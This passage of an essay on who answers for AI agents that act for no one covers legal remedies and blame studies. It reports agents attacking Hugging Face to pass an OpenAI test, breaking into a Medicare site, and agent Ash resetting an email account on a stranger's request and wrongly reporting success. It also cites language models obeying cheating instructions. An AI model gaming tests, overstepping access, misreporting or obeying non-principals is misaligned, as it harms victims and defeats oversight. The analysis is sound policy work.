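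The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The agents sought the score that OpenAI had told them to pursue, but in a way that defeated its reason for testing them. A good score was useful to OpenAI only as a sign of the agents' ability, and a score obtained through the attack would not show that. Of the four incidents, this comes closest to agents following aims of their own, but they were still trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set.

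### An agent that obeyed a stranger

In these incidents the agents went too far while pursuing something their principal wanted. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe agents that also worked for people who were not their principals. The team gave a group of OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, chat access and file storage, and ran each one around the clock on a rented machine. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

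One agent, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. His colleague Natalie told Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep this secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete her email. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its own email setup and reported that the job was done.

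The AI system had locked itself out of the account without deleting the secret, which Chris could still see in the mailbox on the email provider's website. "You broke my toy," he said, and reinstalled the email system by hand.

Ash's behavior was typical of the agents in the study, which carried out most of the requests they received from non-owners, even when the requests served no interest of the owner. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. The agents did refuse some requests that looked suspicious. Another agent, Doug, declined to arrange a meeting with its owner for someone it treated as untrustworthy, but revealed the owner's private email address while doing so.

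Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, so their examples show that such things can happen but not how often. They say they don't know who is responsible when an agent has to choose between its owner's interests and a stranger's request. In the case of the email account, though, someone was behind what Ash did. Natalie asked for the reset and confirmed it twice. Chris had not authorised it, but he had given Ash the power to carry it out and had left Ash open to requests from others. Both knew they were taking part in an experiment, so neither did anything very wrong, but outside a laboratory people might blame both of them.

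If the dead man's newsletter ran on an agent like Ash, it might soon be acting for someone. A reader could ask it to print something unkind about a neighbour, and it might agree. The reader would then be behind that story, although she would not own the program and might not know that nobody else was in charge of it.

### How the cases compare

| | Who started it | Whose aim it served | Was the act authorised? | Time until someone identified a person or firm | Who answered |
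|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article about the Matplotlib maintainer | An anonymous operator | The operator's experiment | Not according to him | He came forward the same month, but gave no name | The operator, anonymously |
| RubyGems | OpenAI | OpenAI's, in a test of office work | The work was, the attack was not | Four months | A spokesperson, after outsiders published their findings |
| Medicare site | OpenAI | OpenAI's, in a test of research | The research was, the break-in was not | About eight weeks for OpenAI, twelve for the Australian government | OpenAI's chief strategy officer |
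| Hugging Face | OpenAI | A pass in OpenAI's test, though not what the test was for | The test was, the attack was not | About eight days | OpenAI, which published a report and let METR investigate |
| Ash's email account | Chris | Natalie's | By Natalie, but not by Chris | At once | Chris, who repaired it |

Each of these systems had a living principal who could have stopped it if he had known what it was doing, so none strictly acted on no one's behalf. The four public incidents were unauthorised acts that the victims could not at first trace, and the Matplotlib operator stayed anonymous even when he came forward. Several acts went untraced only because nobody had yet looked hard enough, or because the one party that could have known had said nothing.

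Three of the four also happened inside a large company, which had records to search and a reputation to protect. Its chief strategy officer could answer questions for it in Sydney, much as a river's guardians can answer for the river. We can therefore identify the firm, but not the people in it who set the tests or decided to wait before telling anyone.

The Matplotlib agent was closer to the strict sense than it appears in the table. Its operator had set it up to work without him. If he had died on the day it published the article, it might have kept running until a bill went unpaid, and nobody would have come forward. Shambaugh would have seen the same agent behaving in the same way. The agent had someone behind it because its operator was alive and willing to come forward, not because of anything in the software.

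### Code that nobody could change

Programs that no one controls are older than today's AI agents. The best-known example is Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. It pools digital money from many people and lets them withdraw it later, so that an observer can't match deposits to withdrawals. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or remove its core programs, and nobody has had that power since.

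The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Some of its users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law allowed the Treasury to block the property of foreign people and organisations, but the court held that the Tornado Cash programs at issue were not property, because no one could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

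The developers fared worse. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Storm's defenders say he only wrote software that others misused. Prosecutors replied that he and his partners kept running a website through which people used the programs, and profited from it.

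A criminal conviction doesn't settle whether someone deserves moral blame, and the jury's disagreement suggests the question was hard. But the two proceedings show that code can belong to nobody while a court still holds the people who released it responsible for their own conduct. This supports tracing and counts against the idea that developers escape responsibility by giving up control of their code.

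Tornado Cash also differs from the newsletter because it has users. Nobody owns its core programs, but they do nothing until somebody sends them money or asks for it back. Every transaction therefore has a person behind it, even if that person is an unidentified thief, so code without an owner can still act for somebody. The newsletter has neither an owner nor a user, since it chooses a story and sends it out without anyone asking it to.

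### Agents that pay their own way

An agent can outlast its owner only if it keeps paying for the computers it runs on. People have proposed such systems for years. In 2016 a group of artists in Berlin described terra0, a forest that would sell licences to cut its own trees and save the income until it could buy itself from its owners. Fagan's newsletter business is also a thought experiment, though it needs only ordinary technology.

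Working AI systems have so far had people closely involved. Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey launched on the social network X in 2024, became famous for having money. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and it later received large holdings of a joke cryptocurrency it had promoted. But having a wallet does not make a program independent. Ayrey looked after the account and the funds, so the bot had an operator in the ordinary sense.

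The agents that Hu and Rong describe would go further, because no single person could switch them off. Each technology they need exists, but it is a much larger claim that an agent can combine them, earn more than it spends and repair itself without help.

The study by Shapira and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that agents could operate without people in early 2026. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, woke them every 30 minutes to look for things to do, but even when told to act on their own, they usually asked a human for instructions. Most also needed people to install their software and restart failed tasks. Shapira and colleagues add that faults in OpenClaw may have been partly responsible. One agent did spend hours setting up an email service by itself.

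The Hugging Face attack suggests that this evidence is quickly becoming outdated. By July a single agent could organise hundreds of others in work that went on for days. But they still depended on OpenAI for every computer they ran on, and the attack wound down once many of their runs had ended. Agents this capable have already shown that they can put a computer to use, so the harder problem for them may be getting one that nobody will switch off.

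We should also be careful not to infer too much from the lack of a confirmed case. People learned that someone was behind each of the four incidents because somebody noticed the harm and because a principal existed who could own up, if only anonymously, or be found. If a program with no owner had broken into the Medicare site and read the same files, there would have been no security team to discover it in August and nobody to send the email in September. By Kwon's own account, the Australians might then never have known about it.

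## Whether people feel and assign less responsibility when a machine acts

When a program has no owner, outsiders have to notice the harm it does and stop it. Suppose the dead man's newsletter has 5,000 subscribers. Any subscriber who knows the story about the restaurant is false could tell the hosting company, but each might assume that somebody else already has. Psychologists have studied this kind of inaction since the 1960s. More recently, they have studied whether people behave worse when a machine does the work for them, and whom onlookers blame when a machine does harm.

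### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments and none had called the police. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected instead that each witness had done less because so many others were there.

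Darley and Latané asked students in New York to discuss the problems of college life over an intercom, each sitting alone in a small room. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and about two minutes later the intercom cut him off. His voice and all the others were recordings. The one real student, usually a woman, could not talk to the others or find out what they were doing. The researchers timed how long she took to leave her room to get help.

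| Other listeners she believed there were | Number of students | Went for help before the intercom cut him off | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the man was all right.

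Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. They thought that the pressure to help, and the blame for not helping, were shared by everyone listening. They also thought that a student might do nothing because she assumed someone else had already gone for help. This second explanation is different, since a person can feel fully responsible and still do nothing if she believes help is on its way. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it measured what the students did and not how responsible they felt. When Darley and Latané asked them, the students in the larger groups said they had known others were listening but that it had made no difference.

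With more listeners, the man would have been almost as likely to get help, but he would have waited longer for it. If five people each have a 31% chance of going for help, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes is 84%, almost the same as for one person alone. Darley and Latané calculated that within 45 seconds a lone listener would have helped him about half the time, and a group of five not at all.

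In 2016 the *New York Times* admitted that it had exaggerated how many people witnessed the Genovese murder and how much they understood. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled studies of more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others did make people less likely to help, but that the effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during about nine out of ten conflicts, and someone was more likely to do so when more bystanders were present.

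People in a street can see one another and can see that nobody has acted yet. The newsletter's subscribers are more like the students, because each reads the story alone. The hosting company, the language model's developer and the payment firm are in a similar position, since each may know that the others could act but not whether they have.

### Cheating by turning a dial

The newsletter's owner set the program to work, so he was not a bystander. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people in his position in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their first experiment, 597 Americans saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a claim of ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to report through a program, which they could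 instruct in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each roll | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Choose one of three sets of past reports, some more honest than others | About 50% |
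| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The odds of honesty were nearly 13 times as high with the two explicit methods (entering the rolls or writing rules) as with the examples or the dial. In a second experiment with 801 people, 596 were offered a program and could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they were honest at much the same rates as in the first experiment.

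Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. Part of the difference could come from the scoring, since six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, even the one closest to full accuracy. But the pattern also held when they compared the numbers people reported, where a single notch makes little difference, and when they put clearer labels on the dial.

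The newsletter's owner had something like this dial. He told the program to get clicks and never had to write a rule telling it to print accusations without checking them. Having to write that rule might have made him stop and think.

In two experiments, people asked for similar amounts of cheating from human and machine assistants, so the results above don't show that people treat machines worse. Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a person and once for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two. In a similar experiment about tax that went to the Red Cross, people wanted a human agent to declare 85% of their income and a machine to declare 83%.

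The larger difference was in how often people and machines obeyed dishonest instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, human agents obeyed about 40% of the time, even though they earned more by obeying. Three of the four language models obeyed 98% of the time, and the fourth 79%. In the tax experiment, the models obeyed about 60% of such instructions and people about 25%, though many of the people compromised by declaring only part of the income. A firm warning about the specific task, placed at the end of the instruction, prevented much of the cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

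This matters for the comparison with companies because an employee might refuse a dishonest order, as many people in these experiments did. A principal who delegates the work to a machine may lose that check without intending to.

It is harder to say whether the participants felt less responsible. Köbis and colleagues asked them how guilty and how responsible they felt, but could find no clear interpretation of the answers about moral emotions. Somebody who turns a dial to "maximize profit" may feel less responsible, or may feel just as responsible but think nobody can prove anything. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) describes more direct evidence from a 2024 paper by Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian. When people made decisions together with an AI system, they tended to claim responsibility for good outcomes and assign it to the machine for bad ones. According to the title of Dong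 and Bocian's paper, people do this for their own wrongs but not for other people's, which looks more like self-interest than a settled view about machines.

### How onlookers divide the blame

Sparrow thought people would typically "baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023), a draft of a paper they published the following year. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of his example of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. In their version, a general had sent the aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot was human for some readers and an AI system for others. The readers then rated how responsible the pilot and the general were on a scale from 1 to 7.

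Researchers usually report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Overall | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General more responsible if he sent the AI pilot | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

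People blamed the AI pilot less than a human pilot, but they were still willing to blame it. Its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale overall, though in Japan it was not reliably different from the midpoint. When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings of the pilot and the general, the result did not differ significantly between the human and AI pilots. People seem to have moved blame from the AI pilot to the general.

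Kneer and Christen also conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but their figures do not support this very well. The general got more blame for sending a machine than for sending a man. They point out that he still got less blame than a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself, but the general and the pilot did different things. They also cite an experiment by Till Feier and colleagues (2022) in which superiors escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to machines than to humans, so the evidence is mixed.

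In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 Americans about both responsibility and punishment. Participants read a story about harm in medicine or war, in which the agent was an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, their wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They did not think the machines were very aware of what they had done (0.54). On average, they doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or serve as retribution, but they thought it could learn from its mistakes.

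Lima and colleagues told some readers that the agent was "supervised by a human" and others that it was "completely autonomous". People held the autonomous agents slightly more responsible. The agent's autonomy accounted for about 1% of the variation in their answers, compared with about 35% for whether the agent was a human or a machine. When the machine was autonomous, people blamed the supervisor less and others connected with it, such as its manufacturer, more.

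Joo tested whether people blame an AI system more when it seems to have a mind. In one study, 163 people read about a program that had done something wrong, such as putting hospital staff in the wrong order for vaccines. Some also read that the program was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had a dog. They blamed the program more than the others did (3.0 against 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7). They did not blame the company any less, and if anything blamed it slightly more.

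In another study, Joo asked 101 people to divide 100% of the responsibility among an AI system that had shown violent videos to a small child, the people who made and managed it, and the government. Giving the system a name and a hobby raised its share from 6% to 10% (*d* = 0.35) and lowered the company's from 29% to 23% (*d* = 0.34). Both results are weak, because they would not have been significant under the stricter test that most psychologists use. The format may also have produced part of the shift, since giving the machine more of a fixed total leaves less for the others. When people could rate each party separately, as in the study with the hiker, they held the company no less responsible when its machine was likeable.

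The readers in these experiments rarely blamed the machine alone. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, concludes that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents without believing that the systems are conscious or have free will, and that people also hold users, programmers and manufacturers responsible. According to Kneer and Christen, an earlier experiment by Kneer and Michael Stuart found that people judge a reckless AI system much as they judge a group agent. List, who argued that companies and AI systems are alike in the ways that matter for responsibility, might welcome this result, but people could judge the two alike and be wrong about both.

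Who carries out the act may also matter. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a human and an AI system each sometimes gave the instruction and sometimes carried it out. The results fit earlier findings that people see whoever carries out an instruction as more of a cause. People might therefore see the newsletter program as more of a cause, because it chose the story and sent it without anyone's help.

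### Taking the principal away

In all of these stories, somebody was behind the machine or at least in charge of it.

| | What the researchers varied | Who was behind the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | How people gave instructions, and whether the agent was human | The participant, who kept the money |
| Kneer and Christen | Whether the pilot was human | The general |
| Lima and colleagues | Whether the agent was human, and whether someone supervised it | A supervisor and a manufacturer, among others |
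| Joo | Whether the machine seemed to have a mind | A company or other institution |

None of the four varied whether the machine had a principal. Lima and colleagues came closest with machines described as "completely autonomous", but a machine can operate autonomously and still act on someone's behalf, and even theirs had a supervisor whom people could blame. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people in which a human and a machine each contributed independently to a harm, so participants again had a human to blame.

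*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) compares how mock jurors divided the fault for a harm before and after the AI system was removed from the parties they could blame. The paper relates this to what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the nearest human operator takes too much of the blame. A study of ownerless systems would have to test how people assign fault when the machine is present but has no human behind it.

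A study could use the restaurant story for this. Everyone would read about the same program, false story and closure. In one version the owner is alive and still takes the income, and in another he died years ago and nobody has taken over. A third version would have an owner who is alive but whom nobody can find, since readers might react more to the lack of a name than to the lack of a principal. A fourth would replace the program with a small publishing company.

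Readers would rate the owner, the program, the developer and the host on separate scales, so that blaming one would not force them to excuse another. They would also say who should explain, who should pay and whether anyone should suffer for it, with "nobody" as a possible answer to each question. With about 150 readers for each version, the study would have a good chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Kneer and Christen found for the general.

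If people want to assign a certain amount of blame to someone or something, their ratings of the program and the host should rise when the owner is dead. If they see the closure as more like a natural event, such as a landslide, those ratings should not change. They might also blame a dead owner as much as a living one, as someone who traces blame to earlier choices would expect.

A second experiment could adapt Darley and Latané's design. Participants would play subscribers who notice that the story is false and can report it with one click. The experimenter would vary how many other subscribers there were and whether the owner was alive. The owner's death might make people report the story more often, because they know nobody is in charge, or less often, because they think nobody will read the report.

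### What people's judgements are evidence of

Even a perfect version of these experiments would not settle who is to blame in the restaurateur's case, because the experiments measure only how much responsibility people feel and assign. The students who thought four others were listening may have felt less responsible for the man on the intercom, but each could have gone down the corridor to help him as easily as a student who thought she was alone. People's answers also depend on how the researcher asks, but a company does not become less responsible for its program because a questionnaire asks for percentages.

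Experiments can test some philosophical claims, though, because those claims are partly about what people think. Sparrow's remark about baulking is one, and it seems to be wrong about his own example. A responsibility gap requires that blame at least seem called for, and Kneer and Christen give good evidence that it does when an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers, whether a person or a machine is flying it. But a survey cannot settle whether anyone meets the conditions for blame, which is a matter for argument.

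The delegation experiments suggest that ordinary people become less scrupulous when they can give a machine a vague goal, whatever they feel afterwards. People who know this about themselves have a reason to write explicit rules and check what the program does with them. This matters more if the program may outlive them, because they won't be there to reconsider. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

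The studies of blame also suggest how the public would react if someone blamed only a program. Many people would agree that it deserved some blame. But the participants who wanted to punish machines mostly doubted that punishment would do any good, and those who had to divide up the responsibility gave the machine a tenth of it at most. They could assign the rest to companies and programmers. The restaurateur's neighbours might be more willing to accept blaming only the program if they knew that its owner was dead, or they might blame the hosting company.

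## Whether the law can supply a responsible human or a substitute

The restaurateur's neighbours can blame anyone, but she needs a defendant to get money or an order to take the story down. Courts often make one person pay for what another did, usually by finding the person the wrongdoer was working for. That approach is hard to apply to the dead man's newsletter because it was operating on no one's behalf.

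### Why agency law needs a principal

The law makes an estate agency liable for wrongs its employee commits while acting for the agency. If he acted for nobody, he alone would be liable. A program that acts for nobody cannot be liable in the same way, because it has no legal standing.

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, discussed this problem using HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills most of its spaceship's crew. He thought the machines of 2014 were still tools, so courts could hold the people who built or used them liable under ordinary law. HAL had defied its instructions, and Vladeck argued that it had become the agent of no one, like an employee who goes off on his own business. The surviving astronaut couldn't sue HAL over the deaths either. A US appeals court had remarked that "robots cannot be sued" in a 1984 case about a defective robotic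 pitching machine.

But a program probably cannot depart from its employer's business in this way. The American Law Institute's rules treat a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that this counts against companies. An instrument cannot pursue business of its own, so a company cannot excuse itself by saying that its software did.

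Air Canada tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him that he could buy a ticket at full price and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this. When Moffatt asked for the difference, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument. It treated the chatbot as part of the website and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow the tribunal, but the law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to reach the same result.

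Moffatt won against Air Canada because the airline owned the website and could pay. Calling the newsletter program a tool helps the restaurateur less, because the law holds a tool's user liable and nobody is using this program.

If a machine does harm because people designed, built or programmed it badly, Vladeck would apply ordinary product liability. If nobody can trace the harm to human error, he would have courts treat the accident itself as proof of a defect, even when the evidence points the other way, because the law does not usually leave a loss with an innocent victim. The manufacturer would then have to pay everything, since it could not recover money from a supplier without showing that the supplier was at fault. Vladeck therefore suggests making all the firms that worked on the machine share the cost, which he describes as insurance that a court compels them to provide.

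That would work for a driverless car. But the developer of the newsletter's language model and the volunteer who fixed its email software never worked together, so a court could hardly treat them as partners in a newsletter business.

Vladeck also mentions that a driverless car could hold its own insurance policy, with a kill switch to disable the car if the policy lapsed. This suits the newsletter better. A newsletter program with such a switch would have stopped when nobody renewed its insurance.

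### Where five kinds of liability fail

Rajagopalan sorts AI agents into three categories by who is behind them. In the first, a single firm builds and deploys the agent, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In the second, the developer and the deployer are separate but known, like a language-model company and an estate agency. In the third, neither can be identified. She tests five kinds of liability on each category. In the abstract that Marginal Revolution published, she concludes that all five fail in the third category because of "the absent responsibility-bearer".

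The restaurateur's case shows how this happens if we suppose that nobody can find out who wrote or launched the newsletter program.

| Kind of liability | Who normally pays | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The principal of whoever did the harm | A principal |
| Products liability | The firm that made or sold a defective product | A maker or seller, since nobody knows who wrote the program and nobody sold it |
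| Enterprise liability | A business, for the harm its activities cause | A business that the program belongs to |
| Negligence | Whoever failed to take reasonable care | A person whose care a court could examine |
| Strict liability | Whoever keeps a dangerous thing, whether or not they were careless | A keeper |

Strict liability is the most common proposal for harm that an AI system does without anyone's fault, but the victim still needs a defendant.

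Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI largely fits traditional liability rules. He and Rajagopalan can both be right, because those rules depend on someone having built or deployed the system, which has nearly always been the case so far.

The restaurateur might also sue the hosting company. In the United States, a 1996 law mostly protects hosts from claims over what others publish on their servers. In the European Union, a host can lose its protection if it learns that material is illegal and leaves it up, so her letter of complaint would matter more there.

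A dead owner also differs from an unknown one because people can often sue a dead person's estate. English law has allowed this for most wrongs since 1934, even if the damage came after the death. A reader harmed by the newsletter's careless medical advice might therefore have a claim. But the law excludes defamation, which is the obvious claim over a false story about a restaurant. The family may also have spent the inheritance years ago.

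### Six layers between a program and a person

Rajagopalan's remedy has six layers, which she assembles from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. For the newsletter, they might work like this:

- **Registration.** The owner enters the program in a public register before he starts it.
- **Identification.** The program gives its registered number whenever it sends an email or takes a payment, as an aircraft displays its tail number.
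- **Verification.** The bank and the hosting company can check that the number is genuine.
- **Financial responsibility.** The owner buys insurance against the harm the program may do.
- **Lifecycle traceability.** The register records every change of owner and every major change to the program.
- **Suspension.** Someone has the power to stop the program.

These layers are meant to ensure that there is always someone to pay and someone who can halt the activity. Registration and identification would help less than the other layers with the newsletter, because the owner they would identify to the restaurateur is dead. They are more useful when the owner is hard to trace, as when a rival orders the story and hides behind shell companies. Two similar proposals would also help more with hidden owners than with dead ones. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register modelled partly on those for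 companies and securities, and AI Frontiers combines registration with reports on how agents behave once they are in use.

Financial responsibility and suspension would help even if the owner were dead, provided that permission to operate lapsed unless someone renewed it or kept up the insurance. Some transport rules already work this way, so no official has to notice that the owner has died. An American aircraft registration expires after seven years unless the owner renews it. If an American haulage firm loses its insurance, the insurer has to warn the regulator, and the firm loses its permission to carry goods for hire unless it finds new cover.

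People who want to hide will stay out of any register. *How to Count AIs* argues that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and the law would probably have to forbid banks and hosting companies to serve unregistered agents. Even then, an agent could hold digital money and run on a computer whose owner cannot see what is running on it. A register would therefore catch careless owners more reliably than those determined to hide, but the newsletter's owner was at worst careless.

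### Arresting the program like a ship

Leibo and colleagues would let the restaurateur sue the program itself. In maritime law, a court can arrest a ship that has caused harm, and if its owners don't defend it, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the victim. Courts developed this remedy because ships move and their owners may be far away or hide behind shell companies. A court could similarly seize an ownerless AI system's money or "arrest" its software, and Leibo and colleagues would give the system a form of legal personhood for this purpose.

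In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) object that this misreads the maritime rule. In *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, an American case from 1828, the court claimed authority over the casks so that its decision would bind whoever owned them, not because it held the wine responsible. On this account, suing a ship is a way to reach absent people through their property.

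If Alexander and colleagues are right, the restaurateur needs less than Leibo and colleagues propose, because a court could take the newsletter's money without declaring the program a person, provided the law lets it proceed against that kind of property. But the account would also belong to somebody. A dead man's property passes to his heirs, and in England it passes to the Crown if he leaves no will and has no close relatives. The daughter may therefore own the newsletter's earnings without knowing they exist, in which case the court would be taking her money.

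Software is also harder to arrest than a ship. A ship is in one place, and its owner loses it if the court sells it, but a program can have copies elsewhere. If a court seized one server, a copy on another might keep sending the newsletter. The remedy works best on the money and access to computers, because these are scarce.

### A company that machines run and humans own

*How to Count AIs* opens with a puzzle about identity. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other firms' agents. Three months later, the FBI comes to his house because it has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no company will claim the one that authorised the connection.

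Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think the law needs to link each action to a human, which they call thin identity. It also needs to tell AI actors apart, which they call thick identity, because a penalty deters an AI system only if it falls on the system that did the harm. They propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes as "Owned by humans, run by AIs."

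An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and be a defendant. Its human owners would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AI systems. All acts that carried the certificate, and no others, would count as the company's. The owners would have to be identifiable, and they could be held responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

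Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also expect the arrangement to make AI systems more careful. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. Paying damages would leave the company's managers with less to spend on their goals, so they would take precautions and share control only with systems they trusted. Badly run A-corps would run out of money and disappear.

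The newsletter might ruin several restaurants before the damages bankrupted it, and an A-corp that is already nearly bankrupt has little to lose. The argument also depends on whether a program can take the risk of a lawsuit into account. The newsletter program would not change its ranking of stories to avoid a lawsuit, although a more capable manager might.

The main benefit for the restaurateur is that she could sue a company by name and collect from its account. If the owner died, his shares in the A-corp would pass to his heirs like any other property, but the heirs would have to learn that they had inherited the company.

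### Pomeranians and wolves

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a scheme that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center modelled on medieval English animal law. They classify an AI system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone can answer for it.

| | Someone can answer for it | No one can |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims | Fox: people mostly tolerate it |
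| High risk | Pit bull: closer regulation, and an owner who is liable | Wolf: regulators keep it away from anything dangerous |

Their example of a Pomeranian is MyCity, a chatbot New York City launched in 2024, which told business owners they could take a share of their workers' tips and serve cheese a rat had nibbled. Their foxes are free language models that thousands of people have copied and altered. A wolf would be a network of agents that earn money, write software and create more agents. Weinstock suggests giving such systems digital "dog tags" that show their owner's identity and their permissions. For systems that nobody can trace to a human, he suggests liability like a corporation's, with industry insurance pools or government funds to compensate victims.

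The agents in the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so under this scheme they were escaped pit bulls, although Harvard Magazine presents the attack as a version of the wolf scenario.

The newsletter would presumably count as a fox under the scheme, since nobody would have classed it as dangerous. The creator of a fox could still be liable if he acted maliciously or with extreme carelessness. But putting off a shutdown rule is only ordinary carelessness, so the restaurateur would probably have no claim against him.

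England's Animals Act 1971 offers a better model for dealing with owners who abandon an AI system. Under the Act, someone who gives up an animal remains its keeper until another person takes it on. A similar rule for AI would defeat Cowen's tax dodgers, who disown a system but keep using it. It would not help when an owner has died, because a dead person can't remain a keeper.

### A named human

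Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, by a bioethicist who works in neurointensive care, proposes that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who decides what the agent may do, to whom and with what data. This person answers for the agent's actions even if it goes beyond those limits, and can pause or disable it without having to justify the decision. Anyone the agent affects must be able to trace its action back to the human-of-record.

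This scheme comes closest to restoring the officeholder who, Rajagopalan finds, acts for every river and idol. Unlike an insurer, a human-of-record can apologise, explain and change what the agent does. But the newsletter's human-of-record would have been its owner, so the scheme needs a rule for when the position falls vacant. A law could require each entry to name a successor, and could suspend any agent whose human-of-record did not confirm each year that she was still in charge.

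### The law as it stands

On 1 October 2026 the US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to an operator who knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agents could hack would face criminal and civil liability if they did not put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask courts for injunctions.

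The bill addresses a difficulty with existing hacking laws, which generally require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, as Dickinson Wright explains. A company may not have known that its agents were breaking into anything. Without waiting for Congress, a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

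Graham (2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*) reported that the senators had introduced their bill, but its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. A Senate hearing on rogue agents the day before the announcement ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). In an article dated 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the bill passed.

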